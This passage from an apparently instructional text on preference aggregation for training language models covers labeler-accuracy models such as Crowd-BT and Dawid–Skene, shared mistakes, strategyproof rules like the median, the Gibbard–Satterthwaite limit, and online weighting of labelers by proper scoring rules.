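where $p_k$ is the chance that the labeler reports the true preference and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Take the earlier example, in which the plain model predicts an 82% chance that a labeler prefers the answer naming Ramaphosa to the one naming Zuma. Crowd-BT predicts the same 82% for a labeler with $p_k = 1$, but 69% for one with $p_k = 0.8$ and 50% for one who clicks at random. At 50%, the label has no effect on the scores.

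Crowd-BT also discounts surprising labels. If a labeler with $p_k = 0.8$ chooses Zuma, the label moves the scores only about a third as much as the same choice from a perfectly accurate labeler, because the choice may be the labeler's mistake. If $p_k$ is near zero, the fit reverses the labeler's labels and uses them as good evidence. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage because it corrects the work of labelers who are malicious or have misunderstood the instructions.

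Like EM, the fitting procedure alternates between estimating scores and estimating accuracies, and it can get stuck at a poor solution. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with $p_k = 1$ for every labeler if most labelers are good, and with their results on golden questions otherwise. If a developer has no expert answers, they suggest using pairs that more than ten people have labeled with at least 90% agreement as golden questions.

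In their experiments on real data, modeling the labelers' accuracy improved the final ranking. Their main result, 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labeling cost, comes from a version that also chooses which pair to label next and who labels it, so it doesn't measure the benefit of weighting alone. This version sometimes selects a pair whose answer is already fairly certain in order to test a labeler, and otherwise selects the pairs most in doubt.

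### Rating users by a known gap between models

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to test ordinary users without known answers or several people judging the same pair. Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. In the proposed test, one response comes from a model that the company knows is stronger and the other from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random, who should choose it half the time.

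Let $\mu$ be the rate at which fully attentive users prefer the stronger model, and $a$ be a user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The user then chooses the stronger model's response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + a\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time and a half-attentive one 70% of the time. This approach is closely related to Crowd-BT, since $a$ equals $2p_k - 1$ on any single comparison, but it rules out users who are worse than random. The company can estimate $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. An EM algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across users and how attentive each one is likely to be. In their experiments, Cai and Li trained only on data from the users ranked most attentive.

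Cai and Li tested this on about 400 simulated users, each with up to 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the attentive users' choices, and for less attentive users a coin toss sometimes replaced the model's choice. They trained two language models with DPO, once on all the labels and once on the labels from the top 80% of users. Removing the bottom 20% raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version in all eight cases, by between one and eight percentage points. In one case it rose from 63% to 67%.

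The reward model that judged these wins had also produced the good labels, so the improvement partly reflects better agreement with that model. On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, which don't have this problem, the changes ranged from a 0.6-point fall to a 3-point gain. The experiment shows that the method can find random clickers when they behave as the method assumes, but real users may be careless in other ways, such as always choosing the longer response.

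The benefit of filtering also depends on the size of the gap. In another set of runs, filtering raised the win rate by six points when $\mu$ was 0.98, by four when it was 0.74 and not at all when both responses came from the same model. Knowing exactly who was attentive would have brought the win rate to 67% in each case. A wide gap makes users easier to rate, but Cai and Li warn that very weak responses can make the comparisons less useful for training.

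### Shared mistakes

The log-odds rule adds up votes on the assumption that labelers judge independently. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call this the rule's only truly restrictive assumption, since a developer can easily estimate how often each answer is correct.

Suppose the developer in the five-labeler example hires six more people with an accuracy of 0.6, making ten in all alongside the best labeler. If they all err independently, the weighted vote is right 90.6% of the time, up slightly from 90%. But if the ten all rely on the same website and always vote alike, their combined weight of 4.05 exceeds the best labeler's 2.20, so they win every disagreement. The weighted vote is then right only 60% of the time, 30 percentage points less than before the new labelers were hired.

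Estimating accuracy from agreement makes this worse. The ten labelers always agree with each other, so the Dawid–Skene model estimates their accuracy as close to 1. The best labeler agrees with them 58% of the time and gets an estimate of about 0.58. In the worked table, Ana and Ben ended with perfect scores because they gave the same five answers, which would also happen if they had both consulted the same chatbot. A labeler might also copy the majority on purpose to earn more weight. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that EM-based weighting schemes largely assume truthful reports.

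The developer can model the dependence between labelers. Two independent labelers with an accuracy of 0.6 should agree on 52% of questions, so a pair that agrees on nearly everything probably shares a source. The developer can then treat the ten labelers as one with a weight of 0.41, so that the best labeler decides the answer again and accuracy returns to 90%. Detecting the problem requires golden questions or some other outside check, because two excellent labelers can agree just as often as two people copying the same mistakes. Hiring people with different backgrounds also helps, if they are less likely to share false beliefs.

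### Minority tastes that look like errors

Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT both assume that labelers are trying to report one shared truth. When labelers have different tastes, these methods treat the majority's taste as the truth and rate everyone else as inaccurate.

Suppose 80 of 100 labelers prefer short answers and 20 prefer long ones, and all get every fact right. If half the comparisons depend on facts and half on length, the 20 match the majority on half the comparisons. Their estimated accuracy is 0.5 and their weight is zero, so the developer loses their correct votes on the facts as well as their views on length. If all the comparisons depend on length, their estimated accuracy is close to zero, and both models reverse their labels and count them as support for short answers. In an unweighted fit, those labels would have narrowed the gap between the scores for short and long answers.

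Fitting separate groups of labelers can prevent this. Cai and Li tested this approach on 5,000 simulated users in two groups. Attentive users preferred the stronger model 60% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. The algorithm was given each user's group but not these two rates, and its estimates moved toward the correct values for both. It also recovered the main features of how attentiveness varied. They suggest that in practice the groups might be doctoral students in different fields whose questions stay close to their research.

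The company has to know the groups in advance or find them from other information. If a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, attentive people with that user's needs may prefer it 60% of the time. Or such people may always prefer it, but this user is attentive only a fifth of the time. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because both fit the choices equally well.

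Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy for hired labelers, in which the company gives someone the same comparison twice and checks whether the two labels match. A person with unusual but stable tastes passes this test, while someone who clicks at random matches only half the time. The test detects this kind of low effort, but it is a poor measure of whether a labeler has the facts right. A person who always picks the shorter response without reading either one would also pass.

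An aggregation method can also separate quality from group taste. Stanford's textbook chapter describes how Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, models a rating as the sum of several parts, including the note's general quality, the rater's generosity, and how well the note's slant matches the rater's views. A note needs a high enough quality score to appear. Suppose 80% of raters give a note +1 because it suits their side and the other 20% give it −1. Its average rating is 0.6, but its quality score is zero if the two sides are placed at equal distances from the center. A note that everyone rates at 0.5 has a quality score of 0.5 and ranks higher. Raters in the minority don't lose influence for disagreeing with the majority. But the quality score leaves out whatever divides the groups, so it can't be used to decide how long an answer should be for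 people who want long ones.

### Too few labels per person

With only a few labels per person, a weak labeler can easily look accurate by luck. If each labeler in the five-labeler example answers five golden questions, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the four weaker labelers gets all five right. That labeler's estimated accuracy is then 1, which gives an infinite log-odds weight, so their vote overrides the votes of all labelers with finite weights. The best labeler has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake.

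Agreement-based estimates have the same weakness. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents a software package for fitting the Dawid–Skene model, reports that EM often gives implausible probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Partly for this reason, the package uses Bayesian methods by default, which combine each labeler's record with a prior assumption about how accurate labelers tend to be.

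For golden questions, the Bayesian correction is simple. Berend and Kontorovich replace the raw log-odds with

$$\ln \frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like imaginary right and wrong answers that everyone starts with. If both are 1, a labeler who gets five out of five gets a weight of $\ln 6$, or 1.79, instead of infinity. A labeler who gets 90 out of 100 gets 2.11, close to the 2.20 that an accuracy of 0.9 deserves. The rule is optimal if the prior assumption correctly describes the labelers.

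Berend and Kontorovich compared these weighting rules in simulations with five experts. When they drew the experts' accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, the Bayesian weights did best at every sample size. The raw log-odds weights needed about 60 test answers per expert to outperform a cruder rule, which sets each weight to the expert's estimated accuracy minus one half. In a second simulation, with accuracies chosen to make the cruder rule look as bad as possible, the raw log-odds weights did so after about 13 answers per expert.

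Contractors can supply that many labels. Those who ranked responses for Ouyang and colleagues each covered about 800 prompts on average. Many chatbot users will give only a handful of labels, and even 50 leave considerable uncertainty. With 50 comparisons from a half-attentive user, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 when $\mu$ is 0.9, and about 0.29 when it is 0.74. Cai and Li reduce such errors by using the pattern across all users as the starting assumption for each one. Learning that pattern also takes data. With 200 users and 50 labels each, the estimates describing it were off by up to 12% or 20%, depending on its shape. With 800 users and 200 labels each, they were off by at most 0.5%.

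A developer with too little data for precise weights can use the crude rule and lose little accuracy. In the five-labeler example, it gives the best labeler a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.1 each. The vote ties only when the other four all disagree with the best labeler. If a coin toss settles those ties, the result is right 89.5% of the time instead of 90%. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when accuracies are known, the crude weights never lower any group's chance of a correct result by more than one sixteenth, or about six percentage points, compared with precise weights.

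## How labelers gain by misreporting, and aggregation rules that resist it

Weighting labelers by accuracy relies on them reporting what they think. But some labelers care how the trained model will behave, and they can get a model they prefer by giving false labels. How much they can gain this way depends on the aggregation rule, and under a few rules they can gain nothing.

### Averages reward exaggeration

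Suppose three labelers score how cautious a model should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer uses the average. Their ideal settings are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so honest scores average 0.6. The labeler who wants 0.4 can report 0 instead, which lowers the average to 0.47. The one who wants 0.9 can then report 1, which raises it to 0.5. At that point two of the three scores are false, and no labeler can bring the average closer to their own ideal by changing their score.

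Accuracy weighting makes exaggeration more effective. If the developer trusts the 0.4 labeler most and gives them half the total weight, honest reports average 0.55. That labeler can move the average to 0.4 by reporting 0.1.

Using the median, or middle report, removes this incentive. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 0.5. The labeler who wants 0.4 can report anything below 0.5 without changing the median, and reporting above 0.5 moves it further from 0.4. Similarly, the labeler who wants 0.9 can't raise the median and would lower it by reporting below 0.5. The third labeler wants 0.5 and already has it. The median is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

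This requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each labeler has one ideal setting and likes the result less the further it moves from there in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, with such preferences, the strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike are all medians, some with fixed extra reports added. The guarantee fails for someone who wants 0.4 but prefers 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because they think half-hearted caution is useless. If that person reports 0.9, the median becomes 0.9.

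The median also doesn't depend on how far the other reports are from it, so it would still be 0.5 if the most cautious labeler wanted 1 instead of 0.9. The median still maximizes social welfare if each labeler's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to their distance from the result, but if it grows with the square of that distance, the average of honest reports gives higher welfare. A developer can count an accurate labeler's report several times, and the median stays strategyproof as long as the number of copies doesn't depend on what that labeler reports. But a labeler with more than half the total weight decides the result alone.

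### Burying a rival under Borda's rule

Preference labels compare whole responses, which rarely fit on a single scale. In the earlier example, six labelers rank three answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. The Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda's rule, so it puts B first, with a Borda score of 0.7 to A's 0.6.

Now suppose three of the six who favor A rank B last by claiming to prefer C to B, and answer the other two comparisons honestly. B's share against C drops from 100% to 70%, which lowers its Borda score to 0.55, and A wins. If only two had done this, A and B would have tied. The four who favor B can't undo this, because they already rank B first and A last.

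Suppose the six value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the four value B at 1 and A at 0. The switch from B to A then gains each of the six 0.1 but lowers social welfare from 0.94 to 0.60. The tactic can also hurt everyone. If three equally large groups each have a different favorite, and each ranks a fourth answer second to keep its rivals down, the fourth answer wins even if all three groups consider it the worst.

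In practice the developer trains a policy on the scores, so whether misreporting helps labelers depends on how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, B is about 21 times as common as A when everyone reports honestly, but only about 4 times as common if even one labeler falsely reports preferring C to B. If three do so, A becomes about four times as common as B, and the expected utility of each of the six rises from 0.90 to 0.98. With $\beta = 1$, the same three false labels lower it from 0.84 to 0.75, because the worthless answer C becomes nearly twice as common.

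Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify a case where the ordinary pooled fit is strategyproof. They assume that honest labelers always choose the answer they prefer, and that the trained model only chooses between two answers at a time, with the probabilities the fit predicts. They also assume that the model faces the same mix of comparisons as the labelers did. In the example, with all three pairs equally common, honest labels lead the model to choose A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. The three false labels leave A at 40% and move ten percentage points from B to C, which nobody in the group of six wants.

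A chatbot, by contrast, writes one answer out of countless possible ones, and training pushes it toward the answers that score highest. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, preference collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a small set of high-scoring outputs. Training less aggressively against the reward model therefore weakens one motive for misreporting, but the resulting model follows the labels less closely.

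### Overstating a preference

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want to influence the policy itself. In its model, each of $k$ labelers labels $n$ comparisons that the developer chose in advance. A labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and their utility is the average reward they get from the trained policy. To misreport, a labeler picks a false set of weights and labels every comparison as a person with those weights would.

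Suppose one labeler values only detail and another only warmth, each at 1 per unit. Answer X has 0.5 units of each, while answer Y has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. A developer who fits a separate reward for each labeler and maximizes their sum chooses X, because its total is 1 and Y's is 0.75. The labeler who wants detail can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Their reported value for X then falls to zero, which lowers X's total to 0.5, and the developer switches to Y. The misreporting labeler's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to zero.

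Protecting the worst-off labeler doesn't stop labelers from gaining by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same lie to MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest utility among the labelers. If the second labeler values detail and warmth at 0.5 each, the method again chooses X when both labelers report honestly. The lie makes X appear worthless to the first labeler, so the method chooses Y instead.

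A labeler can do more damage by overstating a feature nobody cares about. In a simplified version of their example, ten labelers each give detail a weight of 0.09, and an eleventh gives warmth a weight of 1. Answer X has one unit of detail. Answer Y has 0.01 units of warmth and one unit of bullet points, which none of the eleven value. If everyone reports honestly, X wins with a total of 0.9 to Y's 0.01. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, Y's total rises to 1 and it wins. True total utility falls from 0.9 to 0.01, while the eleventh labeler gains only 0.01.

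Labelers can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would, even though each label only records which answer is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. A labeler with a weight of 0.09 on detail chooses an answer with one more unit of detail 52% of the time, and a labeler with a weight of 1 chooses it 73% of the time.

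The developer could stop the bullet-point trick by rescaling every labeler's weights to the same overall size. But this would also discard honest differences in how strongly labelers hold their preferences, and a false report of disliking warmth would still work. After rescaling, that report has weights of 0.71 and −0.71, and Y still beats X by 0.53 to 0.50. These attacks apply to methods that fit each labeler separately. In the ordinary pooled fit, each labeler's share of the labels limits their influence.

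### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Better rules can block particular kinds of misreporting, but in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on all rules without randomness. If at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues derive a bound on welfare from this by treating an election as a labeling problem. The candidates become answers to a single prompt, and each answer has its own feature, so a weighted sum of the features can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler gets a utility of 1 from their favorite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and nearly 0 from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, which leaves it two options.

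A strategyproof method can always follow the same labeler. Suppose there are ten labelers, and the one it follows wants an answer that the other nine rank last. That answer gives an average utility of about 0.1. The other nine all want that labeler's second choice, which would have given almost 1. The method can instead choose from the same two answers in every situation, but this gives almost nothing when everyone dislikes both. In the worst case, then, a strategyproof method with $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

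The theorem assumes that labelers could have any possible ranking of the options. It doesn't rule out the median when preferences are single-peaked, because single-peaked preferences exclude many rankings. It also doesn't apply to choices between two answers, where a majority vote is strategyproof. The theorem also assumes that the developer can't pay labelers in ways that make honesty worthwhile, and under its definition, a rule is manipulable even if a profitable lie exists in only one unusual situation.

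Randomized rules can be strategyproof, but only in limited forms. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a later theorem of Gibbard's, which by their summary restricts strategyproof rules to lotteries over dictatorships and rules limited to two outcomes. Gibbard's 1977 theorem, for rules that use only rankings, is slightly more permissive because it allows any strategyproof rule that consults a single voter. One such rule draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between that labeler's top two answers.

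In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example for this part of the proof, every labeler has a different favorite but they all share a second choice. With ten labelers, the coin-toss rule picks the shared choice half the time and gets about 55% of the best welfare, well above the supposed limit of 10%. But the bound holds if the example is changed so that each labeler has two private favorites and the shared choice comes third, because the coin-toss rule then never picks the shared choice and gets only 10%. The same fix works for any lottery of this kind when there are enough answers, because no lottery can give a high probability to every position in a ranking. The bound is less certain for randomized rules that also respond to how strongly labelers feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues call describing all the strategyproof rules of this type a long-standing open problem.

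### Following one labeler at random

The simplest strategyproof lottery draws one labeler at random and gives that person their favorite policy. Nobody gains by lying, because a labeler's report matters only when they are drawn, and then they get what they asked for. If utilities are never negative, this lottery achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare. Write $u_i$ for labeler $i$'s utility, $\pi_i$ for their favorite policy, $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest social welfare and $W$ for social welfare. Then

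$$\mathbb{E}[W] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{u_i(\pi_i)}{k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{u_i(\pi^*)}{k} \;=\; \frac{W(\pi^*)}{k}$$

The first step drops everyone's utility except the drawn labeler's, which can only lower the total. The second step holds because labeler $i$ likes $\pi_i$ at least as much as $\pi^*$.

The guarantee no longer holds if utilities can be negative. Suppose nine labelers get a utility of 1 from answer X and −1 from answer Y, while a tenth gets −10 from X and 10 from Y. Y has the higher average welfare, at 0.1 against −0.1. A random draw chooses X nine times out of ten, so its expected welfare is −0.08, which is worse than giving no answer if no answer counts as zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random draw can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a majority with weak preferences overrides someone with strong ones.

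They found less trouble in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The largest welfare losses occur only with a particular pattern of opposed preferences, which didn't appear in these data. On kidneys and food, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt. Some of the 2,387 labelers in the chatbot data ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare.

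In the setting with two answers at a time, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the lottery's average effect, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by giving different answers at different times, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each labeler. The developer can also give some labelers a higher chance of being drawn, provided those chances don't depend on what the labelers report. Accuracy weights based on agreement between labelers fail this condition because they are calculated from the reports.

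### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues return to the median to escape the $1/k$ limit. They add a restriction on what policies can do and accept a small remaining incentive to misreport. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make a labeler's own labels most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry weights to each labeler's own labels.
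2. Draw a confidence region around each labeler's estimate, large enough to contain the weights they were labeling by with high probability. More labels make it smaller.
3. Collect every possible median. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region, take the median of the weights on each feature separately, and repeat for all other picks.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

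Suppose three labelers put weights of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 on warmth, and training can set the model's average warmth anywhere from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm). The average weight is just above zero, so a developer who used it would make the model as warm as possible. The labeler who dislikes warmth could turn the average negative by reporting −1. The median stays at 0.1 however much that labeler exaggerates.

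The same argument works for every feature if the developer knows the reported weights exactly. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. A labeler whose own weight has the same sign as the median already has what they want. A labeler whose weight has the opposite sign can't change the median's sign, because exaggerating their weight leaves the median where it was.

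The remaining incentive to misreport comes from uncertainty in the estimates. If each estimate could be off by 0.2, the median weight on warmth could lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3. A warm model risks a loss and a cold one risks a larger loss, so the method picks a neutral model. The labeler whose true weight is 0.1 would prefer a warm model and can get one by exaggerating that preference. Reporting 0.5 moves every possible median above zero, which gains this labeler 0.1.

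With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from any misreport is limited to

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of labels per person and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly labeler $i$'s comparisons cover all the policies that training could produce, and it is large if the comparisons leave some possible behavior almost untested. Quadrupling the number of labels per person halves the limit.

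A separate bound covers the welfare lost compared with the best policy:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimating each labeler's weights from limited data. Its factor $\kappa^*$ depends only on how well the comparisons from the labeler with the worst coverage cover the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for honest labelers and for those who follow any strategy that is never worse than the alternatives. In this method, labelers who follow such a strategy at most exaggerate their real likes and dislikes.

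### Where the guarantees break down

The welfare bound is informative only with a great deal of data. Because the second term has a factor of $k$, doubling the number of labelers requires about four times as many labels from each to keep the term the same size. A reward model can easily have 4,000 features. With 40 labelers and 10,000 comparisons from each, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ is then about 25. If utilities are no larger than 1, a bound that large guarantees nothing. The method may still do better in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

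The first term has a more serious problem, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. That happens if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but it can fail when they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, suppose four-fifths of users give information about the grant a weight of −0.1, and the one-fifth who need the money give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, so mentioning the grant raises welfare, but the median is −0.1 however many users take part. The median therefore resists exaggeration partly by ignoring strong preferences that may be sincere.

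The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. If length is the only feature, this can't represent a person who likes answers of medium length, since a weighted sum always favors the longest or the shortest answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers can handle such preferences by adding features, such as the square of the length. But another assumption is that the achievable policies form a box, meaning that training can set the average of each feature to any value in its range, whatever the others are. Adding squared length conflicts with this, because a model can't write long answers while keeping their squared length small.

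If the box assumption fails, labelers can again manipulate the median, even with perfect data. Suppose a strict word limit means that a model can be detailed or warm but not both. One labeler gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth 0.6. The other two give detail 0.3 and 0.8, and warmth 0.1 and 0.4. The medians are 0.5 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so the developer makes the model detailed. If the first labeler falsely reports a weight of 0 for detail, the median for detail falls to 0.3 and the developer makes the model warm instead, which the first labeler prefers by 0.1.

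Finally, each labeler's comparisons have to cover every policy that training could produce, including bad ones, because a misreport could lead to any of them. A guarantee of good performance usually needs data only about the best policy. Covering $d$ features requires at least $d$ comparisons per person, but many chatbot users supply only a handful. Kleine Buening and colleagues also rely on the developer to choose the comparisons so that labelers can't affect their own coverage, whereas chatbot users and Arena voters write their own prompts.

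### How realistic the threat is

These results show that labelers can gain by lying, but they have to know which lie would help. To pull an average down, a labeler only needs to know that they want a lower result than most people do. To bury B, a labeler has to know that B is the main rival, that C has little chance, and that the training method rewards a response for beating weak alternatives. Labelers rarely see each other's labels or learn how the company combines them. Each also controls only a small part of the data, about one-fortieth on average for the contractors who worked on OpenAI's instruction-following models.

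Contractors' reasons to misreport usually have little to do with the model's behavior. Users and public voters, however, will use the model afterwards, and an organized group of them could supply many labels. Yet Cai and Li observe that research on labelers' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. The people most likely to care about the model's policy also supply the fewest labels each, and Pessimistic Median of MLEs offers the least protection when each labeler supplies few labels.

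There is little evidence that labelers misreport strategically in practice. The strategic labelers that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze are hypothetical. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design payments that make honest reporting worthwhile. They motivate the work with the example of online rating systems, where users may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view, but they give no data on how often this happens. Ordinary preference datasets can't show whether labelers are misreporting, because a strategic label looks the same as an honest label from someone with different tastes. A developer could learn more by telling a random half of the labelers that their labels will shape the next model and the other half that they won't, then comparing the two groups' answers.

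Developers can also measure how much a labeler could gain by misreporting if they simulate their own training process and search for the misreport that benefits the labeler most. Designers of automated auctions already use this kind of search when they train systems, and they penalize any gain it finds. An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates the gain, so a rule can look strategyproof during training but fail against a participant who searches harder.

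Existing accuracy checks catch only some of this behavior. The three labelers who falsely prefer C to B disagree with the other seven on that pair, so a method based on agreement would give the three less weight. A labeler who exaggerates a sincere preference is harder to spot, because they give the same answer every time the company repeats a comparison. A consistency check would rate them as more reliable than an honest labeler who sometimes wavers.

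## Giving more influence to labelers who prove accurate

A developer who works with the same labelers for months can check some of their answers against what later happened. If a labeler reports that a road is congested, traffic sensors will eventually show whether it was. The developer can then give more weight to the labelers who turned out to be right. This gives labelers who want influence a reason to be accurate, but some ways of updating the weights still reward them for reporting something other than what they believe.

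### A weight that shrinks with each error

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed an update rule for labelers who judge language models' answers. In their extended paper of 2026, Hao and Duan apply it to phone users who report on traffic or on whether a radio channel is free. In each round, labelers see pairs of responses and state the probability that the first response in each pair is the right one. The developer averages these probabilities, counting each labeler in proportion to their weight, and trains the model on the result. Once the outcome is known, the developer multiplies each labeler's weight by

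$$1 - \alpha\,(\text{reported probability} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the first response was right and 0 if it was wrong. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much the weights change in response to errors. If a round has several questions, the developer averages the squared errors before multiplying.

Suppose one response claims that Route A is congested and the other that it is clear. Mia puts the chance of congestion at 0.9 and Tom puts it at 0.6. Both start with a weight of 1, so the aggregate is 0.75. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the road turns out to be congested, Mia's weight falls to 0.995 and Tom's to 0.92, which gives Mia 52% of the influence in the next round. If the road is clear, her weight falls to 0.595 and his to 0.82, and her share drops to 42%. Weights never rise under this rule, so labelers gain influence when other people's weights fall faster than their own.

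### Why the error is squared

Tom believes the road has a 0.6 probability of being congested. Hao and Duan give an example of a rule that would give him more weight for exaggerating. A labeler gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome (1 if the road is congested, 0 if it is clear), 0.5 for a report between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and nothing for a report further off. If Tom reports 0.6, he gets 0.5 when the road is congested and nothing when it is clear, so his expected weight is 0.3. If he reports 0.8, he gets 1 when the road is congested and nothing when it is clear, which doubles his expected weight to 0.6.

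Squaring the error removes this temptation. For a labeler who believes $b$ and reports $p$, the expected squared error is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 \;=\; (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The labeler can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p = b$. Tom expects an error of 0.24 if he reports 0.6 and 0.28 if he reports 0.8. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives people their best expected score when they report their true belief. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because Tom would minimize his expected absolute error by reporting 1.

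Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting maximizes a labeler's expected weight in every future round. Each round multiplies the labeler's weight by a factor, so the labeler does best by making each factor as large as possible. This argument holds only if the labeler regards the outcomes of different rounds as unrelated.

### How close the aggregate gets to the best labeler

Regret is how much worse an aggregate did over time than the single best labeler in hindsight. Here it is the aggregate's total squared error minus the lowest total that any one labeler achieved. With $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, Hao and Duan prove that

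$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \qquad \text{if} \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{T}}$$

The proof compares the labelers' total weight with the weight of the best labeler. When the aggregate does badly, most of the weight must belong to labelers who made large errors, so the total shrinks quickly. But the total can never fall below the best labeler's weight, which shrinks slowly. The aggregate's total error can therefore exceed the best labeler's by at most $\ln N/\alpha + 9\alpha T/8$. The first term is the extra error from learning too slowly, and the second is the extra error from reacting too strongly to single rounds. The recommended $\alpha$ makes the two terms equal.

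With 100 labelers and 10,000 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.02 and the bound is 455, or less than 0.05 per round. An aggregate that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is useful. But Hao and Duan suggest that a round might last a week, in which case 10,000 rounds would take 192 years. Even falling below 0.25 per round would take the bound more than six years. The rule may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but a developer who wants the guarantee needs outcomes that arrive within hours or minutes.

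A small $\alpha$ also makes accurate newcomers gain weight more slowly. Suppose a newcomer starts with half the weight of an established labeler and has an expected squared error 0.05 lower. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the newcomer's expected weight can take up to 686 rounds to overtake the established labeler's, according to Hao and Duan's bound.

### Averaging, copying the majority, Hedge and the median

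Under a plain average, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If one labeler is always certain and right while nine are always certain and wrong, the average gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, so its squared error is 0.81 in every round.

The expectation–maximization (EM) method estimates accuracy from agreement, so a labeler can earn weight by copying the majority. Suppose five labelers all have an estimated accuracy of 0.7, and four of them report that answer A is correct. The fifth is 90% sure that the correct answer is B. If she reports B, the algorithm gives A a probability of 0.93 and credits her with 0.07 of a correct answer. If she reports A, the probability of A and her credit both rise to 0.99. She can do this without seeing the other reports if she can guess what most people will choose, which is easy when the wrong answer is a popular misconception. The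 algorithm doesn't use outcomes, so her credit stays the same even if B later proves correct.

Hedge, a standard method for learning whom to trust, does use the outcome. It multiplies each labeler's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{squared error}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Hao and Duan show that this rewards exaggeration. The exponential curve flattens out, so a very large error reduces the weight by less than it would under a straight line, and labelers can gain slightly by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. With $\eta = 0.5$, a labeler who believes 0.8 maximizes their expected weight by reporting 0.85. But exaggerating raises that weight by only about 0.1%, and with $\eta = 0.02$ the best report is 0.802. At small step sizes, Hedge is almost the same as Hao and Duan's rule.

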